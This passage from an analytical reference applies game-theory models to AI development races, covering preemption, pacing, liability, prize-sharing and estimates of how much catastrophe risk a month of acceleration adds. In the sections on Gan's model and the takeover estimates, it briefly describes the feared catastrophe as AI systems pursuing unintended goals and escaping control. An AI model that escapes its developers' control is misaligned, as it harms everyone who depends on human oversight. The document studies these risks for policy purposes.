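The finding that more firms raise the risk of doom assumes a fixed pool of resources for the whole industry. This assumption fits a careful lab that hires researchers away from its rivals or buys chips they would have bought. The finding does not cover a lab that also enlarges the pool by bringing new investors into the field.

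In the model, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI as long as the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

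In another example made up for this reference, a firm values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 0 and doom at −3, and the chance of doom is 40% whoever builds AGI. The firm that builds AGI has an expected payoff of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. If two rivals will race regardless, a third firm that stays out expects −1.2, because it shares in any doom. If it joins and has a one-in-three chance of winning, it expects −1.0. Joining is therefore the better choice for the third firm, though all three would be better off at 0 if none of them built AGI.

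This is close to the argument that somebody else would build it anyway, and the third firm in the example makes nobody safer by acting on it. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues can't produce this situation, because somebody always builds the AI and the teams therefore have no AI-free outcome to prefer.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical size. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), more resources may make AI safer when there are few firms, because developers can then put more into safety as well as capability. This implies that above the critical size, more resources make doom more likely.

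That complicates the case for restricting chips. Cutting every firm's resources delays AGI, but it makes AGI safer only when there are more competitors than the cutoff. With fewer, the system that eventually arrives is more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting the ones that remain.

The critical size also complicates the case for a careful entrant. If the extra firm pushes the field past it, money that used to make the labs safer starts to make them more dangerous. It is unclear how close the present field is to that point, and neither the paper's abstract nor the university's summaries give a figure.

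In both models, each firm chooses only once and must give up speed to gain safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that a lab can instead do safety research with computing power that would otherwise serve its customers. New capabilities then arrive on the same dates as before, but customers get less service.

In Gan's baseline scenario, a lab uses half of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. A regulator allows customers to lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. Moving that much to safety, and using more of it early, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous case. These figures rest on people's judgments of the risk, and Gan's model has one regulated lab with no rivals that react.

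If a careful entrant takes the computing power for safety work from serving customers, the effect is like that of the head start above, since safety rises without lowering the score. I doubt a private company can do much of this, because customers also fund its next model and rivals can pick up the ones it turns away. Gan also reports that one frontier lab's 2026 accounts show at least 73% of its spending on computing power going to uses other than serving paying customers. That leaves the lab at most 27% to draw on, well below the 45% in the scenario.

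### A cautious public entrant

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues single out a public entrant, which the Harris School of Public Policy describes as a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed. The project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. The school adds that Switzerland is advancing a similar model.

The abstract says that such a project can improve welfare "in some environments", but neither it nor the university's accounts say which environments or explain why the private firms slow down. The full text of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is generally open only to subscribers. Citing the paper as evidence that a cautious entrant helps in general would be a mistake, and citing it as support for a private company would be a bigger one.

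Lowering risk also doesn't always improve welfare in this model, because AGI brings large benefits and safety spending delays them. A public project could reduce the chance of doom and still lower welfare if it delayed the benefits for long enough. It could also increase both the chance of doom and welfare.

The two models seem to disagree about how rivals react. In the university's model, private firms slow down when a cautious public project enters, while in the committed-newcomer calculation the incumbents rush. This may be partly because of what the incumbents lose if the newcomer wins. The calculation has so far assumed that they regard the newcomer's safe success as a disaster. That assumption may be reasonable for a private competitor that would take the whole market, but it seems too strong for a public project that shared its results with everyone, including the incumbents.

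We can test this by giving the incumbents a separate enmity towards the newcomer, while they remain as hostile as ever to each other:

| Incumbents' enmity towards the newcomer | Risk at μ = 1 | Risk at μ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 49.9% | 30.7% |
| 0.5 | 42.8% | 17.7% |
| 0 | 28.9% | 0% |

*Calculated for this reference, with a flawless newcomer and an enmity of 1 between the incumbents.*

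Incumbents react the opposite way when the newcomer is cautious. At μ = 1 and with no enmity towards the newcomer, each incumbent raises its safety from 50% to 68%. Incumbents have no reason to cut corners to overtake the newcomer, because doing so would only replace a certain success with a doubtful one. At μ = 1.5, both incumbents respond to the newcomer by taking every precaution.

This may or may not be the mechanism in the economists' paper, but it suggests that an entrant's funding and purpose matter as much as its caution. A taxpayer-funded project can operate without customers or any prospect of profit, so it can share what it builds. A private lab has to promise its investors a large part of the prize, and its rivals stand to lose that part. The lab could reduce enmity by binding itself to share its winnings, as in the windfall agreements described in the previous section.

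Public money doesn't guarantee low enmity. A firm that expects nationalization if a government project succeeds has a lot to lose from that success. A rival state may see another country's public project as its most threatening competitor. A project too far behind to win has no such effect. In the first table, at μ = 0.5, the flawless newcomer never wins and the incumbents behave exactly as before.

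### Whether rivals believe it

All of these results assume that the incumbents believe the newcomer's promise. If they instead mistake the newcomer for an ordinary competitor, they cut their safety to the level they would choose in a three-way race. The newcomer then does almost as much damage as a reckless lab would, even though it keeps its word and takes every precaution. The total risk is 65.8% with μ at 1 and 45.1% with μ at 1.5.

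The incumbents would have reason to doubt the newcomer's promise, because the temptation to cheat is greatest for the labs that promise the most. Suppose the flawless newcomer at μ = 1 secretly has the same preferences as everyone else. If it keeps its promise, it achieves a safe win 3.7% of the time. If it quietly lowers its safety to the level that suits it best while the incumbents still trust it, that rises to 16.6%.

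A smaller commitment to safety can benefit the team that makes it. The Harris School of Public Policy says that a firm that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously can leave every competitor better off, itself included. The static race gives the same result. With three ordinary teams and μ at 1, each team has a safety level of 33% and an 11.1% chance of a safe win. If one team can bind itself to a safety level of 44%, its own chance of a safe win rises to 11.7% and each rival's rises to 13.5%, while the total risk falls from 66.7% to 61.3%. The commitment must be binding because, once the others have become more cautious in response, the team that made it would do better by breaking it.

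The public accounts of the economists' model don't settle what would make a commitment convincing. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* examines this problem for rival states, which can't directly see whether the other side is complying. In RAND's model, each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Until AGI arrives, the two states then repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to others that it is holding back. Mutual doubt can then keep both states from becoming more transparent, even if both would prefer restraint.

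In that model, fear of catastrophe makes a state that would share in the disaster less tempted to break the agreement. But RAND finds that this fear doesn't stop a state whose only aim is to get there first. Deterring such a state requires a real chance that it will be caught.

If the same holds for companies, a careful lab's sincere fear of disaster isn't enough to reassure its rivals. They would need to check what the lab is doing, through audits or records of how it uses its computing power. A government project has the same problem, since a later government can change the project's instructions.

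RAND also finds that verification deters cheating less when AGI looks imminent, because little time is left to punish a cheat. A penalty imposed after AGI arrives, such as a smaller share of the benefits, might still deter cheating at that stage.

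## Races over time: when rivals rush and when they wait

Real labs watch one another's releases, adjust their speed in response and choose when to deploy, which the teams in the static race do not do. A dynamic model, in which competitors make choices over time, can include a lab that waits because it expects others to wait, and one that hurries because it expects a rival to move first.

Two recent models differ on whether greater danger discourages racing. In one, labs deploy at the same point however severe the disaster would be. In the other, enough danger makes all-out racing not worthwhile. This matters to a careful lab because its patience may be wasted if a rival uses the time to overtake it.

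### Deploying before a rival does

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, describes two developers that are each able to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Deploying costs I. With probability s the system is safe and brings a prize P, of which the follower gets a share q. Otherwise both developers suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. (Tan's own symbols for s, P and q are π, V and S.) The expected payoffs are

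Leader: (1 − q)sP − (1 − s)D − I

Follower: qsP − (1 − s)D

Both lines contain (1 − s)D, because the follower gets no protection from having waited. A developer rushes to deploy once leading is worth more than following. Setting the payoffs equal removes D and gives the preemption threshold:

P = I/((1 − 2q)s)

Deployment is worthwhile in itself only when the leader's payoff is above zero. That requires the prize to exceed a survival threshold:

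P = (I + (1 − s)D)/((1 − q)s)

Between the two thresholds lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where developers deploy although they expect to lose by it.

In an example made up for this reference, I is 10, D is 100, s is 80% and there is no prize for the follower. The preemption threshold is then 12.5 and the survival threshold is 37.5. At a prize of 20, the leader expects −14 and the follower −20. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, since each would get 0, but each would rather lead than follow. Doubling D raises the survival threshold to 62.5 and leaves the preemption threshold at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes at which rivals race at an expected loss, without delaying either of them.

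If the follower gets nothing, the region exists for any D above zero. If it gets a share q below one half, D must exceed qI/((1 − 2q)(1 − s)). The paper's printed condition is different and does not follow from the paper's two thresholds.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that refrains from a first strike keeps the peace, which is worth 0, so the loss from war still affects its decision. With the numbers above, it would strike only if the prize exceeded 37.5, and a larger loss from war would raise that figure.

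### How far the cancellation goes

The severity of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still matters because an unsafe system brings no prize. If s falls from 80% to 40%, the preemption threshold doubles to 25. This weakens Tan's conclusion that a "warning shot" (a limited disaster caused by AI) would do little to slow the race. The conclusion holds if developers learn from the disaster only that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. If they also learn that their systems are less likely to be safe, they should wait longer.

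The comparison also assumes that a rival is about to deploy. If the rival would hold back for good, a developer facing a prize of 20 is choosing between −14 from deploying and 0 from holding back, so it should hold back too. An outcome where both wait is then as stable as one where both rush.

Waiting is harder to sustain if the prize keeps growing. Suppose both developers plan to deploy when the prize reaches 37.5, where the leader breaks even and the follower still expects −20. Each does better by deploying slightly before the other. Both can foresee this, so the planned date gets earlier until the prize is only 12.5 and leading is no better than following. I think this is the best argument for the suicide region, but Tan compares payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the optimal timing to future research.

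### The saviour premium

A careful lab believes that its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Write m for the difference, which is the safety margin, and let s now stand for the lab's own probability of success. With nothing for the follower, leading beats following by

sP − I + mD

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It brings the harm from a catastrophe back into the calculation, where it now gives the lab a reason to hurry. In the running example, a lab that puts its own chance of a safe system at 85% and its rival's at 80% has a preemption threshold of 5.9 instead of 12.5. If it puts its own chance at 90% and its rival's at 80%, the threshold is zero and the lab will deploy for any prize.

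Tan names Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI as examples of this reasoning. Amodei's Race to the Top is meant to rule out such haste, but the premium could still affect a lab that accepts his account, because the premium works through what the lab expects to happen if it waits.

If the lab is right about its rival, the premium reflects a real benefit, because when somebody is going to deploy tomorrow anyway, it is better that the safer lab does. But the lab deploys earlier than it otherwise would, and in this model the probability that a system is safe rises with research time τ as 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. Suppose that after 20 months of research the careful lab's system would be 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 80%. If the careful lab deploys after 14 months instead, its system is only 80% likely to be safe, no better than its rival's would be after 20.

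Two labs can also each believe they are the safer one, and then both hurry, although at most one is right. A lab that knew it was the more dangerous one would wait. If it were 80% safe and its rival 90%, its threshold would rise from 12.5 to 25. So part of the problem is overconfidence, which an outside assessment of both labs' safety might reduce.

### Liability and prize-sharing

A regulator can stop D from cancelling by charging the leader alone. If the leader must pay K when its system turns out unsafe, and the follower gets nothing, the preemption threshold becomes

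(I + (1 − s)K)/s

A planner who counted both developers' losses would wait until the prize reached (I + 2(1 − s)D)/s. Tan therefore sets the liability K at 2D, which in the example is 200 and raises the threshold to 62.5. A liability of D would raise it to only 37.5, where deployment covers the leader's own losses but not the follower's.

Nobody can collect damages after a global catastrophe. Tan therefore proposes a deposit, held in escrow or in a catastrophe bond, which a developer loses if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The formula, by contrast, charges the developer only if the system proves unsafe. Because a developer that deploys without a certificate is certain to lose its deposit, a smaller deposit is enough to deter it, 2(1 − s)D, or 40 in the example. Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin. Smaller deposits would still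 raise the threshold, and full liability is more realistic for disasters that people survive.

The alternative is to give the follower more of the prize. The share that brings the preemption threshold up to the planner's is

q = (1 − s)D/(I + 2(1 − s)D)

This is 40% in the example and approaches 50% as D grows. At exactly 50%, nobody wants to lead, because the follower gets the same prize without paying for deployment.

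Both remedies delay deployment until the prize is 62.5. At that point, the 40% share removes the follower's expected loss, so both developers break even. The liability of 200 leaves the follower expecting to lose 20 and makes the leader expect to lose the same amount. Tan recommends combining the two remedies because a developer might willingly forfeit a deposit to gain total dominance.

Sharing also helps with a weakness of inspections. If inspectors confirm that a rival is far from being able to deploy, a lab can wait. But if they find that the rival is close, a lagging lab may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. A guaranteed share weakens that incentive because the lab would lose less if its rival deployed first.

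### Pacing instead of racing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that see each other's capabilities and continually adjust their speed, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). There is no final deployment, and both firms earn profits the whole time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and sets a safety threshold for capabilities. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, a catastrophe can permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard rate stays level or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold.

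A firm's profit grows in proportion to its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β, which is smaller. Pacing means advancing at speed g, exactly along the safety threshold. A firm that races instead goes faster by 1 − g. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If a firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up (1 − g)α. These two rates are the cutoffs for the hazard:

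- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

If the hazard rises with the gap, the cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant rate that would make racing from the safety threshold just as profitable.

In the middle range, both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring this about alone. Above the upper cutoff, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The hazard depends only on the leader's capability, so the leader can remove the danger alone until the rival catches up.

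In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it draws level with the leader. The leader slows down or pauses to let that happen, sometimes after racing a little further first, and then the two pace together. If they are level but somewhat above the safety threshold, they pause until safety research catches up. If they are too far above it, an agreement to slow down comes too late, and they race on because a long pause would cost too much profit and leave them exposed to the hazard while they waited.

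Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, the hazard is higher, or firms are more patient. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the gap, a racing equilibrium can still exist even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also bounds the danger when firms can use any strategy that depends on the past. A firm can always pause and rely on its rival's own wish to stay in business, and this guarantees it a minimum payoff. No equilibrium can contain so much risk that the firm would get less than its guarantee. If H(t) is the largest cumulative hazard by date t that passes this test, the probability of catastrophe by then is at most

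1 − e^(−H(t))

The bound applies when firms start level on the safety threshold, their discount rate is above α, and safety research moves at more than half their top speed. At the other extreme, if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, they race permanently in every equilibrium from that starting point.

Cooperation between firms is not always the safest course either. For some values in the middle range, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the safety threshold than by pacing, but this form of cooperation adds some danger.

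### Secret progress and distrust

Labs usually have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag between when a firm develops a new capability and when it deploys it and rivals learn of it. During the lag, a firm can race in secret while its rival keeps pacing. The firm keeps the lead it builds even if the rival starts racing once it finds out.

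The table shows how much of this can occur before pacing breaks down. The last column gives the extra profit that deploying the hidden lead would bring, compared with having kept pace.

| Hazard | Equilibria when progress is public | Largest hidden gain at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing | Pacing never survives |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 9% |
| 0.75 | Racing or pacing | 30% |
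| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 84% |
| 1.1 | Pacing | No limit |

*Calculated for this reference from the formulas in* Cooperating against Catastrophe*, with a constant hazard, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.*

Just above the lower cutoff, a modest secret advantage is enough to end restraint. Secrecy also does harm above the upper cutoff, where racing again becomes an equilibrium alongside pacing. The paper suggests that labs could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, track their internal research.

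In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine distrust using a model in which a firm that stops can never restart. They find that two firms will not race forever if each immediately sees when the other stops and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further alone. A firm left running alone would then want to stop too, so its rival can safely stop first. If news of a stop travels slowly, neither firm can count on a prompt response, and racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium.

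In the next version of the model, each firm suspects the other of being a type that never stops, whatever the danger. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

At moderate trust, better monitoring can keep firms from stopping. When a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it loses little by letting the rival stop first, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is even faster. This suggests that partial transparency might leave AI labs all continuing while each waits for the others to stop.

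### Why the models disagree about danger

The results differ partly because "more danger" means different things in the two models. Tan's neutrality result is about the cost of a catastrophe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the rate of disaster rises, and firms lose only their future profits when one strikes. The paper notes that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to society. A higher cost of catastrophe therefore encourages restraint in that model, so the results still differ when we compare the effect of cost alone.

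The main reason is what a lab gets by holding back. In the preemption model, the rival deploys anyway, so the patient lab faces the same catastrophe and also loses the prize. In the pacing model, holding back can prevent the catastrophe and keep both firms in business. A firm can also slow down for a while, see whether its rival follows, and speed up again if it doesn't. After a one-off deployment with a near-total prize, a lab has no later chance to respond.

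Present-day labs look more like the firms in the pacing model, since they release one system after another and earn revenue from each. A system that gave its owner permanent dominance would fit the preemption model better. If labs expect to build such a system by a known date, the final sprint could undermine restraint long before it happens, because no lab has a reason to hold back just before a last round in which everyone defects. An uncertain date leaves more room for cooperation.

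### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a coordination game such as the stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other's choice. An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma therefore needs punishments for defecting, while in a stag hunt each side mainly needs to be confident that the other will comply.

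*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how one game can turn into the other. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI. The first to arrive receives A and the second receives B. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c.

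Against a rival on the baseline path, accelerating brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs c. Against an accelerating rival it brings the same gain at no extra cost, because both countries already bear c. Mutual acceleration is therefore always an equilibrium. Mutual restraint is one too if

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

This condition is much weaker than Tan reports, which is that the cost must exceed the first-mover advantage. Abraham and colleagues use similarly loose wording in their introduction. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, the first-mover advantage is 80, but restraint is stable whenever c is above 16. Since x is between zero and one half, a cost of half the advantage is always enough.

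This small game also covers both sides of the disagreement about danger. The shared cost deters a lab from accelerating if its rival might hold back, but it cancels out of the decision if the rival is certain to accelerate. Tan defends assuming that the rival will accelerate by saying that the race is already under way, so acceleration is the default.

In a repeated version, countries earn returns on ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives, which has a fixed chance of happening in each round. Cooperation is harder to sustain when AGI is closer, meaning that this chance is higher. Suppose the expected gain from accelerating is 16 and c is 7, which leaves a temptation of 9. If the chance is 10%, restraint holds as long as the baseline path earns at least 1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the baseline path must earn at least 9 more.

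*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion. In its build-or-pause game, described in the first section, mutual pausing is stable once the catastrophe probability exceeds W/(W + X), where W is the value of winning and X is how bad a catastrophe would be. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a lab cannot lose to a rival that isn't building. The essay uses this to answer a common argument that losing would be so terrible that no agreement to pause could last.

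But the more a lab fears losing, the more it must trust its rival to pause before it should pause itself. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, with a 20% chance of catastrophe whoever builds. If both labs build, each is equally likely to win. A lab should then pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If losing is worth −3 instead, the figure rises to 62%. (Both figures are calculated for this reference.) The essay accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part, and quotes the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and too tempting.

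Other writers also reject or qualify the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race between states to build superintelligence a trust dilemma. They argue that the race is attractive if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, but that these same assumptions make it extremely dangerous. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish competitor. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when a model of the race includes cumulative existential risk.

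Most of this dispute is about how likely and how bad the players think a catastrophe is. Optimists see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, while pessimists see it as a stag hunt, and two rivals may disagree. If the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever builds, and one player is optimistic enough to build regardless, the pessimist's best reply is to build too. A careful lab facing a careless one may be in this position, so fearing a catastrophe does not make it safe for the lab to wait.

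### The price of patience for a careful lab

How much trust a careful lab needs before it waits depends on the kind of race it is in. The comparisons below are original to this report.

In one illustration from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader is on the safety threshold with a small lead, and the effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle range. If the leader paces until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, the leader earns 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival starts pacing when it catches up, the leader earns 7% more. The leader should therefore try pacing if it thinks the rival is at least 17% likely to join in. Trying it risks little because the leader can see what its rival does and resume racing at once.

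In Tan's model, the same generosity can lead to a large loss. With the earlier figures and a prize of 20, a lab that waits gets 0 if its rival never deploys and −20 if the rival deploys. Deploying first gives the lab −14, so it should wait if it thinks there is at least a 30% chance that the rival will never deploy. That threshold rises to 70% at a prize of 30, and at 37.5 the lab should wait only if it is certain the rival will never deploy.

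A careful lab needs even more trust in its rival than this before it waits, because the safety margin that makes it the better lab to deploy also makes deploying first less risky. If its own system is 90% likely to be safe, its rival's is 80% likely to be safe, and the prize is 20, it loses only 2 by deploying first but 20 if it waits and its rival deploys. It should therefore wait only if it is at least 90% sure its rival will wait too, compared with 30% for a lab with no safety margin.

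In the pacing model, only the leader's capability creates danger, so a careful lab in second place doesn't reduce the risk by slowing down. A careful lab in first place can reduce it, but the pacing equilibrium requires the leader to let its rival catch up. The lab then gives up the lead that was supposed to make its caution effective, and the risk falls because both firms hold back.

A careful newcomer could also upset restraint that already exists. If two firms are pacing themselves because each trusts the other, a third that they can't observe or don't trust may restart the race. By speeding up development, its entry would then add the whole difference in risk between pacing and racing. The newcomer could avoid this by making its progress visible and its promises binding before it gets close to the lead.

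## What a month of acceleration costs

The first section's worked example assumed a round one percentage point of risk for each lost month. Gan's model can replace that figure with a better-argued one. It follows a frontier lab through the takeoff period, from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, and estimates how the risk changes when that period gets longer or shorter. Most of the inputs are people's judgments, so the output is an estimate for anyone who shares those judgments, not a measurement.

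### Compute, capability and knowledge

The milestones and several of the numbers come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation that the forecasting group published in August 2026. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. As in the baseline scenario, half of the lab's computing power goes to capability research and 5% to safety research.

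Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period at a speed of

φ(F) × √(xK)

K is the lab's total computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. Because of the square root, four times the computing power only doubles the speed. φ(F) represents the help AI gives to AI research. At the end of the period, the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. Capability therefore takes about 15 months to get halfway and 3 more to cover the rest.

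Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that protects every later system and multiplies its danger by e^(−S). At the 5% share, S grows by 0.086 a month (the safety yield). At that rate, a year of research cuts all later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan assumes half of this learning would happen even without dedicated computing power.

The danger is that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and escape control. It has two sources. State hazard comes from having a system in use, so it builds up with every month the system runs. Step hazard comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability rises and not on how fast. The total hazard at any moment is

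[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard and k the step hazard per unit of capability, both before knowledge reduces them. Adding this up over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the catastrophe probability is 1 − e^(−H). In the baseline this probability is 75%, so H is 1.39. Half of it is state hazard and half step hazard, and three quarters of the total falls in the last three months. The model counts no danger after the period ends.

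### Knowledge gained minus exposure added

Suppose the lab slows its research just enough to make the takeoff period one month longer. Each capability level then arrives later, when the lab knows more about safety, which cuts the cumulative hazard by 10.8%. The cut would be 11.9% (the safety yield times H, or 0.086 × 1.39) if every level arrived a full month later, but slower research delays the early levels by less than a month.

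But the lab also spends longer at each level, which adds state hazard. The extra month adds 2.6%, less than the 3.9% monthly average at full speed, because about 90% of that month falls in the first half of the capability range, where systems are less dangerous.

The value of a month, V, is the first effect minus the second. In Gan's baseline, V is 8.3% a month, so one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083. A lab that shortens the field's takeoff by a month raises the cumulative hazard by about the same amount.

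A shorter takeoff makes a month less valuable:

| Takeoff period at full speed | Hazard avoided through knowledge | Hazard added by exposure | Value of a month (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 11.0% | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| 12 months | 10.8% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| 18 months | 10.8% | 2.6% | 8.3% |
| 36 months | 11.1% | 0.8% | 10.4% |

*Percent a month, with a 75% catastrophe probability in every row. Gan reports both parts for 9 and 18 months and V for 36; the rest is calculated for this reference from Gan's formulas. Differences are due to rounding.*

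This result follows from keeping the catastrophe probability at 75%. A 9-month takeoff packs the same danger into half the time, so each additional month with a dangerous system adds more risk, while researchers learn about as much from a month of safety research as before. The result may seem backwards, because people who expect a very fast takeoff often want to slow down the most. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff also makes catastrophe more likely would need to raise that probability as well as shorten the takeoff.

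The mix of hazards matters less. V is about 9.4% if state hazard makes up a quarter of the total and about 7.2% if it makes up three quarters. Both values follow from parameters that Gan fitted.

Safety learning matters most, because without it only the exposure remains and V is negative at every research speed in the calibration. In that case, a lab that sped everyone up would reduce the danger. The argument that acceleration is harmful therefore depends on somebody using the time to learn how to make AI safer.

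### The judgments behind the price

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) states that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. It instead derives this safety yield from two AI Futures Project figures for the chance of an irreversible AI takeover: 75% in a full-speed takeoff, and around 40% under a "safety case" regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The AI Futures Project is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of making AI safe, and offers the numbers "for the sake of example".

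Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with safety research continuing. A year is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American development halted. But the project's regime also rewards companies for choosing safer designs, monitoring their systems and withdrawing models caught misbehaving. If some of the fall from 75% to 40% comes from those measures, the estimated safety yield is too high, and so is V.

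The price is very sensitive to this assumption:

| Risk after a 12-month pause | Value of a month (V) | Catastrophe probability added by a lost month |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.3% | 2.1 points |
| 50% | 5.0% | 1.2 points |
| 60% | 2.0% | 0.5 points |
| 67% | 0% | 0 points |

*Calculated for this reference by refitting the safety yield in Gan's model, with an 18-month takeoff and a 75% risk without the pause.*

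Someone who thinks a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 67% should conclude that losing a month during takeoff doesn't change the risk, because slower research throughout that period adds as much danger as it removes. The pause still helps because a full stop at the beginning adds very little exposure.

Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research also puts the takeover risk at 75% in his worst case. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) ranks five plans by how much political will they need. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work, and he puts the risk at 7%. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months for safety work. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company with limited computing power. Plan E is the 75% case, in which almost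 nobody makes a dedicated effort.

Dividing the difference between Plans A and E by 120 months gives an average of 0.57 points a month, about a quarter of Gan's baseline figure. The two figures are hard to compare. The first months of a decade probably achieve more than the last, so the figure for an early month would be higher than the average. But the plans also differ in effort and cooperation, so time accounts for only part of the difference between them.

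The two 75% figures also describe different situations. Greenblatt's worst case, Plan E, has almost no safety work, while Gan's full-speed lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety. If Greenblatt is right about Plan E, the risk in Gan's baseline should be somewhat lower than 75%, so the match between the two figures is weak support for either.

Gan repeats the calculation with a catastrophe probability of 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. V then falls to 1.7% a month. Samotsvety's estimate includes futures in which no such takeoff happens by that date, so Gan regards 25% as cautiously low for a model that assumes one. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers have been 5% to 10%.

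### From months to a safety margin

V measures cumulative hazard, but the break-even formula uses catastrophe probability. The conversion and the figures in this subsection are this reference's own. Extra hazard makes a difference only in cases where the world would otherwise have survived, so a lost month raises the catastrophe probability by V × (1 − R), where R is the baseline risk. Dividing by w, the careful lab's chance of displacing the rival, gives the break-even margin for one month of acceleration:

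m > V(1 − R)/w

At a baseline of 75%, a lost month adds 8.3% × 0.25, or about 2.1 points. At 25%, it adds 1.3 points. If the careful lab has a one-in-three chance of displacing the rival, it needs a safety margin of about 6.2 points at the 75% baseline, or 3.9 at 25%, for each month by which it speeds up the field.

| Baseline risk R | Value of a month (V) | Added by one lost month | Break-even margin at w = 1/3 | Highest break-even risk for the careful lab |
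|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.3% | 2.1 points | 6.2 points | 70.9% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 2.1 points | 6.2 points | 45.9% |
| 25% | 1.7% | 1.3 points | 3.9 points | 22.4% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.6 points | 1.7 points | 8.9% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.3 points | 0.9 points | 4.4% |

*Calculated for this reference from Gan's baseline, where V is proportional to the cumulative hazard.*

In Gan's model, a lost month adds less risk when the danger is small, so an optimist should accept a smaller safety margin in percentage points. But that margin has to be a larger share of the rival's risk. The careful lab has to be about 8% less dangerous than its rival if the baseline risk is 75%, and about 16% less dangerous if it is 10%.

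In the first section's example, with three lost months and a w of 25%, the lab needed a safety margin of 12 points. With Gan's figures for the risk added by each lost month, it would need about 23 points if the baseline risk is 75% and about 16 if it is 25%. A later section considers how many months the field has lost because of a real lab.

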